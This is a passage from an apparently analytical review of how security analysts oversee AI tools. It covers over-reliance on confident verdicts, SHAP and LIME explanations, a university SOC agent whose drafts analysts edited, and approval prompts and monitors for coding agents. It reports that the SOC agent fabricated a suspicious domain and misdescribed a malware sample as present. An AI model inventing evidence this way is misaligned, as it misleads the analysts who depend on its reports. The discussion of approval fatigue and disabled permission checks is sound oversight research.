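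*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, comes closer. In it, 58 people who were not security analysts judged emails or network traffic, first alone and then with a language model, though some of the email group worked in the opposite order. Participants accepted the model's suggestions more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right. The model's errors were real, and so more natural than those in Bono's study. But each person judged only three emails or two samples of traffic with the model's help, so few participants can have seen many errors.

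Fluent explanations may have a similar effect. Rajhans (2026), a manager at the security software company Palo Alto Networks, tested four styles of explanation on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Participants judged alerts fastest when the AI's recommendation came with a short written rationale, and novices sometimes accepted the rationale uncritically. The paper does not report decisions on correct and incorrect recommendations separately, so its evidence for over-reliance comes from trust ratings and how people used the interface.

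The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside security in which 2,784 people doing a labeling task were less likely to correct errors in an AI system's suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In Bono's trial, agreeing and disagreeing each took a single click, but in a SOC, disagreeing with a "harmless" verdict usually means opening an investigation. The trial may therefore underestimate how many of these verdicts analysts would accept at work.

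Training might reduce the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public on an identification task and found that the cadets switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Participants answered once before they saw the advice, so this counts only cases where people abandoned their own judgment. The figures can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, which includes analysts who would have missed the attack anyway.

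Another approach is to give analysts evidence without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), also from CSIRO, presents an assistant that suggests which information about an alert to examine and shows evidence for and against each kind of attack. In a test with 13 people who were not SOC analysts, accuracy rose by 21% and the time per alert fell by 24% when the assistant offered its suggestions once at the start. A more conversational version had mixed results. The test had no group that received a verdict, so it can't show whether withholding one makes people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

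Thurner and colleagues propose a useful experiment in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model, while the researchers varied the reasoning, sources and confidence it displayed. If the researchers also planted several wrong "harmless" verdicts in each queue, and hid the verdicts from some of the analysts who saw the alerts in the same order, they could separate the effects that are mixed together in Bono's trial.

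## Right decisions with wrong reasons: what analysts and explanations can justify

The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial marked each email as malicious or harmless and did not have to say why. A right answer could have come from careful reading, the agent's label or a guess. Organizations that want proof of review usually ask for more, such as a written reason in the ticket. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how often such reasons are correct at the European SOC that supplied the port-scan case.

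### Six alerts from the analysts' own SOC

Twelve full-time analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases, all based on alerts the SOC had received some weeks earlier. For each case they decided whether the alarm was real or false and explained their decision in their own words. They had their usual tools, including the SIEM and the asset database, but could not consult colleagues or use AI. The alerts came from the SOC's standard detection rules, and the SOC was not using an AI assistant, so little of what went wrong can be due to an opaque model.

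| Case | Cause of the alert | Correct answer | What the security tool did | Right decisions, of 12 | Correct reasons, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduled scan by the company's Nessus server | False alarm | Allowed it | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | Developers' traffic, which a special firewall rule permits | False alarm | Allowed it | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | A machine trying to contact a server that controls malware | Real | Blocked it | 9 | 5 |
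| 4 | Windows checking for an internet connection | False alarm | Allowed it | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | Repeated messages caused by unstable Wi-Fi | False alarm | Blocked it | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | A malicious script for PowerShell, a Windows command tool | Real | Blocked it | 10 | 4 |

Three reviewers, one of whom had inside information about the SOC, graded the reasons. They generally accepted a reason if it showed the analyst understood the cause, or if it would have helped another analyst. For Case 1, "nessus scan" was enough. They rejected answers that only repeated the alert's name and never accepted a reason for a wrong decision. The reviewers agreed on 82% of their grades before discussing the rest.

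The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 answers, or 83%. They gave a correct reason for 22 of those 60, a wrong or vague one for 35 and none for three. The headline figure of 39% is the share of correct reasons among the 57 that analysts wrote for right decisions. As a share of all 72 answers, it is 31%. (The case-by-case figures add up to 23 correct reasons rather than 22, a discrepancy that the paper does not explain.)

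Case 2 had the widest gap between correct decisions and accepted explanations. Eleven analysts recognized the false alarm, but the reviewers accepted only one explanation, "developer test". They rejected "download Ubuntu", which named the software involved, because this SOC treats software downloads as suspicious unless the developers' rule covers them. One of the three reviewers had rejected "developer test" as too vague, so under a slightly stricter standard, no explanation would have been accepted.

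### What the 83% shows

Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%, only 16 percentage points below the analysts. Answering this way would have missed every real attack, however, while the analysts recognized 19 of the 24 real alarms (79%) and 41 of the 48 false ones (85%). This is good evidence that they could tell the two apart.

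The analysts' 83% accuracy is weaker evidence that they investigated. An analyst who called an alarm real whenever the security tool had blocked something would also have scored 83%, with five of the six cases right. This rule fails only in Case 5, where the tool blocked harmless traffic. Nine analysts got Case 5 right, so most of them can't have followed the rule in every case. But one explanation in the study read "action was prevented, it is OK", and an analyst who thinks that blocked activity needs no attention would also call Case 5 a false alarm. We can't tell from the decisions alone whether an analyst made that mistake or understood the Wi-Fi fault.

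The correct answer to Case 4 is also uncertain. The paper's summary of the cases lists it as a false alarm, but a footnote calls it a true alarm, because the machine that sent the traffic should never have done so. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score drops to 75%, and always answering "false alarm" would score 50%. Moosmann and colleagues checked the cases against the SOC's incident records, so the inconsistency shows how hard it can be to classify even a "trivial" alert.

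Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts with more expertise or confidence did not give better explanations. One analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons, while one who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. A very confident analyst finished in 18 minutes without examining the detailed log fields and was among the three weakest. But these are examples, and the paper reports no correlation. Experience also varied little within the group. More than 70% had at least ten years in IT, but nobody had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three, so the study can't show whether a decade of triage would help.

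The analysts the researchers singled out as strongest had different backgrounds but worked in similar ways. They used several log fields, compared the SIEM with the asset database and looked for related events. Many of the others complained of missing information, nearly all of which was in the logs or the database. A reviewer with about five minutes per case can't use information that takes ten minutes to find. Whether a reviewer meets Sterz and colleagues' condition of epistemic access therefore depends on time and on how the information is laid out, as well as on permissions.

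These results may understate what the analysts knew. They rarely had to write such explanations, and the study offered no reward for doing well. In their normal work, 92% of them ask colleagues when unsure. Moosmann and colleagues don't claim that the figures apply to other SOCs.

### What SHAP and LIME compute

If analysts struggle to explain an alert, software might explain it for them. The two best-known methods for explaining a learned model's output are SHAP and LIME. Both work on a model whose internals are hidden, because they only require altering its inputs and measuring how its score changes.

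SHAP divides the difference between the model's score for one event and its average score among the event's features. It measures a feature's contribution by how much the score changes when the feature's real value replaces values drawn from other events. This change can depend on which other features the model already has, so SHAP averages it over all the orders in which the features could be added.

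Suppose a detector uses only the source address and the port number, and its average score is 0.10. With the real address alone the score is 0.50, with the real port alone it is 0.20, and with both it is 0.90. Adding the address first raises the score by 0.40, and adding it second raises it by 0.70, so its contribution is 0.55. The port contributes 0.10 or 0.40, which averages 0.25. Together they account for the whole rise:

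0.10 + 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.90

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an event and has the model score them. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, prioritizing the copies that most resemble the original. The explanation is the weight of each feature in that formula. It describes how the model behaves near this event and may not hold for other events.

Both methods explain the model's score, not the event it scored. If a model has learned to flag a harmless quirk of its training data, a faithful explanation will list that quirk as the reason. The analyst has to know enough about networks to recognize that the quirk isn't evidence of an attack.

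The output is also easy to misread. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) reports that LIME gave almost every network connection in a test very low weights for all features. An analyst might conclude that none of the features mattered, when the low weights actually meant low confidence in the explanation. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (2022) adds that carefully manipulated data can make both methods' explanations unreliable, which matters when an attacker may be supplying the data.

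### What analysts liked and what improved their decisions

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed such explanations to ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. Everyone saw two alerts about the same kind of port scan. One came from a written rule that fires when a single source sends more than 50 packets in a second. The other came from a neural network, and participants saw it without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation included a table of the three most important features and a text on how they might have influenced the score.

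Participants liked seeing which features mattered. One said that SHAP and LIME showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work. But participants saw no overall time advantage in either kind of alert, and found that the learned detector's alerts required more knowledge and did not explain enough to support a decision. Many wanted to know more about the model as a whole, which surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details. Participants also considered a detector's past precision relevant. Knowing it would help an analyst decide how far to trust an alert even if they did not understand the explanation.

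The unexpected features could be useful clues or quirks of the training data. The top one in the SHAP table was a protocol label meaning "no next header for IPv6", which has no obvious connection to port scanning. The three features had importance scores of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.09, and the table gave a total of 8.2. If those figures are on the same scale, participants saw about 5% of the explanation. Eriksson and Grov recorded opinions but did not test decisions, so their study can't show whether SHAP or LIME would have helped anyone reject a false alarm.

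*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that also relies on what analysts said, using a survey of 248 SOC professionals and interviews with 24 on four continents. The interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence behind it and the next steps. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores during live work. Participants were also willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The paper presents this as a point in favor of explanations, but it is a warning for oversight because a convincing explanation could lead an analyst to approve a wrong verdict.

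Rastogi and colleagues also propose that trust rises with the amount of detail in an explanation up to a point and then falls. They derived this curve by assigning trust scores to interview comments. But in the comments they published, the average score keeps rising, from 4.8 out of ten for explanations with little detail to 6.5 for a medium amount and 8.3 for a lot. In some of the comments they classed as "high" complexity, interviewees praise simple instructions about what to do next. The unpublished comments may fit the curve better, and several interviewees did say that too much detail slowed them down.

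The paper also reports a test in which analysts triaged ten alerts with a basic display and with one that adapted its explanations to their role. The adaptive display cut the average time from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but the paper doesn't give the number of analysts or their accuracy. With the adaptive display, analysts' trust reportedly matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% with the basic one. An analyst who fully trusted a confident but wrong verdict would count as a success by this measure.

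Experiments that did measure decisions are less encouraging, though their participants were not SOC analysts. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 students to judge whether a model was right in predicting that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year, first without SHAP and then with it. The students were correct 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The researchers had decided that a difference under five percentage points would be too small to matter, and their test showed that the true difference lay within that range, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

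The students took an explanation that matched their intuition as evidence for the prediction, and they usually discounted the model's confidence when an explanation seemed odd. These adjustments did little to improve their answers.

Two experiments with other tasks had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI system's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the style of explanation affected how often people followed an AI system's predictions but had no significant effect on their accuracy.

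Explanations can help, and they raised overall accuracy in the drone experiment. But analysts' approval is a poor guide to whether they work, as it was for the tools in the Navy study. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) describes a useful test in which some analysts reviewing transactions see LIME's explanation and others see one that lists random features. If both groups improve equally, the explanation's content didn't cause the improvement, and simply having something to read may have made the analysts more careful.

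### What a written reason proves in an audit

An auditor who reads a closed ticket sees a decision and a reason, but usually not the true cause of the alert. The reviewers in the European study knew the cause and still disagreed on 18% of their grades. An outside auditor would probably have preferred "download Ubuntu" to "developer test" because it is more specific.

A poor reason is weak evidence of a poor decision. An auditor who flagged every answer in the study that lacked a correct reason would have flagged 50 of the 72, and 38 of those 50 were right decisions.

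A good reason doesn't prove that the analyst checked the alert either. Some analysts in the study pasted the SIEM's output into the answer box. The reviewers rejected these answers, but they were looking for them, and a more detailed alert would have given analysts something better to paste. An analyst could also copy the top features from a SHAP table, and the ticket would then contain an accurate explanation of the model's score even if the analyst had checked nothing. Rastogi and colleagues recommend recording which model produced an explanation, when, and with what settings. This would help an auditor trace an error, but it wouldn't show that anyone had considered the explanation before accepting it.

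Written reasons are still useful because they can name a fact that a second person can check, such as the server's entry in the asset database. The evidence then comes from the second check. If an organization counts completed reason fields but repeats none of the checks, it learns only whether analysts filled in the fields.

### Recognition without words

People can be good at a task without being able to say how they do it. An analyst who has seen the developers' traffic every week may recognize it at once but write a useless explanation in the box. Some participants in the European study said they had judged an alert harmless because it felt normal. *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that stress how much SOCs depend on such unwritten knowledge. On this view, the 39% reflects how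 well analysts write explanations more than how well they judge alerts, and forcing them to justify every decision would waste the time that their skill saves.

This is plausible for Case 2, where 11 of 12 were right. But a feeling that traffic is normal is useful only if it goes away when the traffic is harmful, and intruders try to make their traffic look normal. Analysts also need feedback to make that feeling reliable, and a SOC rarely learns which tickets it was wrong to close.

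Kersten and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt junior analysts' unaided recognition. They watched five junior analysts, each with about three months' experience, think aloud through a total of 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions or unwritten knowledge without considering all the relevant evidence. In an earlier evaluation that the paper cites, analysts who followed a set order of checks had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 86% of the time. A checklist should have helped much less if the analysts' unaided recognition were already sound.

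Pairs of cases that look alike but have different correct answers could separate skill from habit. One port scan might come from the Nessus server and another from a laptop, or the same download might appear once on a developer's machine and once in the payroll office. An analyst who responds only to the general appearance will give both cases the same answer and get exactly one right. An analyst who guesses will, on average, get both right in one pair out of four. With ten pairs, a guesser has less than one chance in 2,000 of getting eight or more completely right, so an analyst who did so would have shown an ability to tell the cases apart, even without a written explanation.

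Staging such cases is practical. Kersten and colleagues created 22 realistic alerts without attacking any machine by replaying recorded attack traffic, with new times and addresses, into a working SOC's sensors. Analysts would need to judge the pairs days apart and among ordinary alerts, or they would notice that the pairs were staged.

A good result would justify trusting the analyst's judgment on that kind of alert, but it would not show that they had properly investigated any particular ticket. To check this, a SOC could review which logs and database entries the analyst opened before deciding, and have a colleague reinvestigate a sample of the same alerts.

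Even an analyst with excellent judgment can leave a problem for the next shift by not recording the reasons for a decision. The developers' traffic in Case 2 was harmless only because a firewall rule permitted it. If the company withdraws that rule, the same traffic should raise suspicion, but a ticket marked only "normal" gives nobody a reason to reconsider.

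## AI-written investigations in working SOCs

The European analysts had to write their own reasons for closing an alert, but an AI agent can now investigate the alert and write the reasons. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a university SOC where an agent investigated alerts and drafted reports, which analysts edited and filed under their own names. The researchers kept both versions of each report, so they could see what the analysts changed.

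Two doctoral students worked in the SOC as Tier 1 analysts during about 14 months of fieldwork. They built the agent around that job, tested it on their own tickets, and offered it to colleagues for the last four months, starting in late April 2026. To reduce the risk of missed errors, only analysts the managers considered experienced got access, which meant at least six months in a SOC staffed mostly by part-time students. By July 31, six of the ten analysts had used the agent on a total of 108 tickets, and three of them accounted for 100. The analysts chose which tickets to give it, so they may have handled the strangest ones without it.

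### How the agent investigates an alert

The agent is a language model with a fixed set of search tools. It runs a search and uses the result to choose the next one, until it has enough information for a report. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe an investigation by an earlier version in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. A sensor had matched a connection from inside the university to the signature of a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider control of a machine. The agent found the connection in the network logs and looked up its destination on VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain and none flagged the IP address. It then found the machine's internal address in another set of logs, used that to find the machine's name, and used the name to identify the owner. It concluded that the machine was probably compromised, and recommended isolating it and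 blocking the domain.

Without the agent, an analyst copies each of these values from one browser tab into the next. The researchers found that this copying took up much of a shift, while deciding whether an alert was real took only a small part. They designed the agent to do the copying and leave the decision to people. It can read data but can't close a ticket, block an address or disable an account. It runs on a computer inside the SOC, so names and internal addresses never reach an outside company.

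The two students timed themselves on eight tickets, doing each one once by hand and once with the earlier version of the agent. They report an average time saving of about 40%, though the published times add up to a saving of 36%. The agent saved 56% on tickets they had already done by hand, but only 4% on tickets where they used it first, because they had already solved those tickets when they did them by hand. First attempts took about ten minutes with the agent and 16 by hand, a saving of 37%, but that is based on only four tickets done each way.

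In the later deployment, nobody timed comparable tickets without the agent. With the agent, the three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including interruptions. The two faster analysts had estimated that a ticket took them about 15 minutes and 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The slowest had estimated eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so the agent may not have saved that person any time.

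### What reached the filed report

The researchers measured reuse with a program that compares the words in two texts and ignores their order. Identical texts score 100%. A report that an analyst writes from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses, machines and signatures as the draft.

This score can stay high even when an analyst makes an important change. When analysts removed only the draft's recommendation, the median score was still 97.9%, and changing "malicious" to "benign" might alter a single word. Two researchers also compared each draft with the filed report and recorded what the analyst had kept, added or removed. They used 30 tickets to settle their rules and agreed on 99% of their judgments about the other 78.

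The median reuse score was 96.7%. Of the 108 reports, 59 scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and 21 fell in between. The researchers conclude that analysts either took a draft nearly whole or wrote their own report. This slightly overstates the split, because analysts kept some of the agent's wording in 21 of the 28 low-scoring reports. But they rarely worked with the agent to improve a draft. Only 17 of the 108 tickets contain any message from the analyst after the opening request. On the other 91, the analyst started the investigation, waited, and decided what to do with the result, though analysts may have rerun some of these tickets. They reran 14 tickets in all, usually after changing the agent's instructions.

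Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 98 tickets (91%), its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the 34 tickets where they rejected the recommendation, they recommended doing nothing instead. The median reuse score on those 34 was still 94.2%, so a manager who looked only at text reuse would have greatly overestimated how often analysts agreed with the agent.

The published counts can be combined to show which verdicts the analysts changed:

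| Verdict in the agent's draft | Analyst closed it as benign | Analyst closed it as uncertain | Analyst closed it as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts agreed with 67% of the draft verdicts overall. They accepted every verdict of benign, but only 34 of the 70 verdicts of uncertain or malicious. Of the other 36, they made 34 less serious and two more serious. They never added an action or strengthened one that the agent had recommended.

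### Deleting the agent's uncertainty

Analysts closed 26 of the agent's uncertain drafts as benign. On 26 tickets, presumably the same ones, they also deleted the statement of uncertainty. Fifteen of the 26 drafts were about Cloudflare tunnels, which let someone outside a network reach a machine inside it. A student might use one to share a project, but intruders also use them to control machines they have broken into, and the SOC's alert named a group that had done so.

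The researchers think the agent was unsure because it didn't know how common such tunnels are at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts did know, which gave them good reason to think that any particular tunnel was harmless. But that knowledge didn't show whether this tunnel belonged to a student or an intruder, so the agent's draft correctly described the evidence as inconclusive.

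If each of the 26 alerts independently had a 98% chance of being harmless, closing any one of them would be reasonable, but there would be a 41% chance that at least one was an attack. Someone reading the filed reports later would see 26 benign verdicts but not which ones rested on a guess about students. A note such as "probably a student's tunnel, owner not confirmed" would take a few seconds to write and would show the next analyst what to check.

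The same deletions make the SOC's records less useful for measuring the agent. If a manager treated the filed verdicts as correct, the agent would appear too cautious on 26 tickets, even though nobody had established what those alerts were.

### Why analysts began to use the agent

Analysts hardly used the agent in the first four weeks, and only three of the 108 tickets come from that period. Its drafts described the results of each lookup in text. The descriptions were correct, but analysts wouldn't accept them, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. This was a reasonable precaution, because a language model can invent a result that looks exactly like a real one. But repeating every lookup uses up the time the agent was supposed to save.

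The researchers then changed the search tools so that each lookup also opened the source's web page and saved a screenshot. The first ticket with these screenshots dates from May 28. The model could only produce text, so it could not have made up the images. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 reports filed after the change. Over the last four weeks of the deployment, they used the agent on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

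The researchers conclude that analysts won't use a draft just because it is accurate, and that they must also be able to verify it quickly. This fits what the analysts told them. However, analysts in this SOC always attached screenshots to their reports, so anyone who used a text-only draft still had to open each page and capture it. The new version saved them that work whether or not they looked at the images, and the paper doesn't report how often they examined the screenshots before filing them. A SOC could separate the effects of quick verification and convenience by showing some analysts the screenshots without attaching them to the report. If those analysts used the agent just as much, convenience would not explain the rise.

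Analysts could also rewrite the agent's standing instructions, and this may have raised reuse. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where they used their own instructions, compared with 69.8% on the 38 tickets with the original ones. Part of this difference comes from layout, since analysts have less to change when a report already has their preferred headings. The two groups also differed in their tickets and analysts.

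But the instructions also control the order of the searches and when the agent stops pursuing a lead. An analyst who normally stops looking once traffic has an innocent explanation can tell the agent to do the same, and will then find nothing odd about the draft. High reuse in such cases partly means that analysts agree with their own habits. One analyst told the agent during an investigation that everything under the university's own domain was "not malicious". This is useful local knowledge, but it could lead the agent to dismiss activity from a university machine that an intruder has taken over.

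### Evidence that nobody gathered

A screenshot lets an analyst confirm that a source contained what the draft reports, but not whether the agent searched the right source. One analyst noticed that a search had found nothing only because the agent had included just one type of log. The screenshot accurately showed the empty result, but that result was poor evidence that nothing had happened.

The backdoor investigation has a similar gap. An analyst could have confirmed all the lookups in the published example without learning which program on the device had made the connection. Knowing the program might have distinguished a backdoor from a browser following a bad link. The agent's conclusion may have been right, but the analyst would not have discovered this omission by checking only the evidence provided.

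Analysts noticed some gaps. On 12 tickets they added details about the device, its user or the content of the traffic that the agent's tools had failed to find. On four tickets they complained that the agent had skipped a step, such as checking Microsoft Defender, and on two they asked for a wider search. They added at least one screenshot on 51 tickets. The paper doesn't report how many of these screenshots showed new evidence rather than pages the agent had already used, but they are some of the best signs that analysts did more than read the draft.

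A missing item is easier to notice when the report has a place for it. Analysts expect to see the device and its owner, so a failed lookup leaves an obvious blank, but nothing in the report shows that a relevant log was never searched. An analyst working by hand can overlook the same log, but might come across something unexpected while moving between tools. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study by Kramer and colleagues of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a language model wrote on its own often left out critical details. A reviewer who sees only such a summary can't find the missing details by checking its sentences against their sources.

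A SOC could test for this directly by replaying a recorded attack, as Kersten and colleagues did, and removing the agent's access to the one log that reveals it. The draft would then contain accurate screenshots and a wrong conclusion. If analysts still found the attack, that would show they look for missing evidence as well as checking what the agent gives them.

### Whether analysts stayed vigilant

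On one ticket about a tunnel, the agent made up a web domain and listed it as suspicious. The domain appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, but its name had the right form for a Cloudflare tunnel, and nothing else in the draft showed that it was invented. The analyst discovered the error only by asking where the domain had come from.

The researchers take this as evidence that analysts remained vigilant and didn't trust the agent blindly. An analyst caught the only invented piece of evidence they recorded in the 108 tickets, which is encouraging, but one case is too few to estimate a catch rate. The analyst also needed a follow-up question to catch the error, and 91 of the tickets contain no such question.

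Analysts also changed the verdict on a third of the tickets and corrected at least one clear mistake, which is further evidence of careful review. In that case, a machine had contacted a website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to a known malware sample as background. The agent wrote about the sample as though it were on the machine, even though its search had found no matching program. It called the alert malicious, and the analyst closed it as benign.

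Analysts rejected six other "malicious" verdicts in favor of "benign," and the researchers considered all six judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a malware signature. The analysts seem to have used "benign" to mean that nobody needed to act. At the supercomputing center, similar traffic might have counted as an attack attempt. Some of the disagreements may therefore reflect different meanings of "benign" rather than the agent misreading the evidence.

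Almost all of the changes made the agent's verdict less serious. They show that analysts were willing to reject its warnings, some of which were probably false alarms, but not whether analysts would notice an attack that the agent had called benign. The analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, so either all 38 were right or the analysts missed every attack among them. It is quite likely that all 38 were right, because real attacks are rare among alerts, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets to find out.

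As a rough comparison, analysts in the phishing trial overturned 14% of the agent's correct "harmless" verdicts. At that rate, the university analysts would have disagreed on about five of these 38 tickets. They may have disagreed less because they had better evidence and had chosen tickets that suited the agent. They may also have read benign drafts less carefully.

The researchers acknowledge that the drafts influenced the analysts, so the analysts can't independently judge the agent's accuracy. They suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets. The best tickets to start with would be those for the 38 benign drafts and the 26 drafts from which analysts removed the uncertainty. The new analysts should not see the agent's drafts.

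Analysts at the university also had reason to be cautious, because the SOC had not officially approved the agent and they used it at their own risk. The researchers say that trust might change if managers endorsed it. Even so, near the end of the study, the analyst who had used the agent most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent). Someone can rely on a tool that heavily and still check its work, but if the whole team worked this way, the SOC would have no recent tickets done by hand to compare with the agent's.

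### Analysts who rarely asked for a verdict

In an earlier study, analysts seem to have done much more of the work themselves. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. According to CSIRO (2025), whose researchers analyzed the data, the analysts worked in Ireland and Canada. They had volunteered for the trial and could use the model however they liked, within the company's rules on sensitive data.

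About 31% of the queries were about commands, usually asking what a command did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rephrasing an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO concluded that analysts preferred evidence and context they could use to make their own decisions.

That may be true, but GPT-4 also had little of the information it needed to give a verdict on an alert. It had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential information. They could paste in a suspicious command, but the model couldn't check whether the machine belonged to an administrator who ran that command every day. The analysts may have asked for few verdicts because they understood what the tool could do.

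Counting requests also understates how many verdicts the analysts received. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behavior and risks, so an analyst who asked what a command did might also learn that it looked like an attack. Singh and colleagues read the answers for context but didn't analyze them systematically or measure whether they were correct. Their data can't show how often an analyst believed a wrong explanation, which could lead to a wrong decision as a wrong verdict could.

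The study contains a few signs that analysts noticed errors. One stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, and two others continued for months despite apparent mistakes. Use was very uneven, since 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly and one sent about 600 queries. The 4% figure is a share of queries, so it mostly reflects the heavier users' habits.

### Tool, task or date

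The 4% at eSentire is how often analysts asked for a verdict, while the 67% at the university is how often analysts kept a verdict that the agent had included without being asked. The same person could easily do both. But the AI did more of the work at the university, where analysts had it investigate the whole ticket, than at eSentire, where they mostly used it to understand a command or improve a paragraph.

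The tool probably explains much of this difference. GPT-4 couldn't search eSentire's logs, so it couldn't have investigated a ticket from start to finish. The tasks also differed, but largely because the tools had different capabilities.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 892 Reddit posts written between December 2022 and September 2025. People discussed general-purpose models more often for jobs such as scripting and report writing, where analysts keep control and can easily check the result. They associated security-specific products more with triage and incident response, where the software acted more independently. They rarely described giving any model full control over stopping an attack. The posters' jobs can't be verified, and some may have written about tools they had only read about. But both kinds of use appeared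 in the same period, so the date alone is less likely to explain the difference.

The date probably does affect how many people use AI. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that 78% of the 536 practitioners in a SANS survey were actively using AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from about half the year before. But 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, and this share had also risen. More people may have found problems simply because more were using the tools, but there was no sign that practitioners had stopped finding errors as use grew.

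Yong Wong and her coauthors interviewed 28 security professionals at 26 organizations about language models. They outlined the study in an early poster, *Perceptions, Barriers, and Integration of LLMs Across the Cybersecurity Workforce*, and presented the results at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) in August 2026. According to *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the interviewees used the models substantially but worried about reliability, checking the output, leaks of sensitive data and guidance from their employers. The Reddit users had raised several of the same concerns.

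Checking can also use up the time that AI saves. SecureWorld's *Why AI Is Actually Increasing the Cognitive Load on Cyber Teams* describes a survey by ISC2, a professional association for security workers, in which 63% said they spent more time reviewing and validating AI output and 89% said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organizations. The university agent's main users all said it saved them time. Both can be true, because someone can spend longer on checking and still finish a ticket sooner. The university agent also presented its evidence in the form analysts already used, which may have made its work easier to check than that of most products.

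The university agent may also have succeeded partly because its builders worked beside the analysts and could answer their questions, fix problems and adapt the reports to what they wanted. The company staff who worked alongside Hahn and colleagues also adopted their tools, so acceptance isn't limited to student analysts. Neither study shows whether analysts would respond the same way to a tool from a distant vendor.

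CSIRO planned to extend the eSentire research with a two-year dataset and analysts' own accounts of their experiences. This could help isolate the effect of time, because the analysts would be at the same company using much the same tool. If they asked for more verdicts over time while the model still had no access to the logs, growing familiarity would explain the increase better than access to better evidence.

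## How people supervise frontier AI agents: approval prompts and the incidents of 2026

The university SOC's agent could search logs and draft a report but couldn't change anything. Agents built on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, edit files, run commands and use passwords, so reviewing their work only at the end may be too late. Developers supervise them in two ways. Either the agent stops before an action and asks the user to approve it, or it keeps working while software, often a second AI model, watches for trouble and people read what the software flags.

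Approving an agent's action resembles a Tier 1 analyst's decision on an alert, except that the user usually also wants the work finished. A monitor resembles a detector, and its reviewers, like SOC analysts, never see what it fails to flag.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different users or prompts, so the increase doesn't prove that people became less careful.

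Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but it can't be inferred from an approval rate, for the same reason that it can't be inferred from an agreement rate in a SOC. If only one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This is evidence that they read the plans, since few people would reject so many without looking at them. But people often reject a plan because they want the program to work differently, and they may still overlook a command that deletes its data.

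The 97% also leaves out commands that never trigger a prompt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

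### What experienced users do

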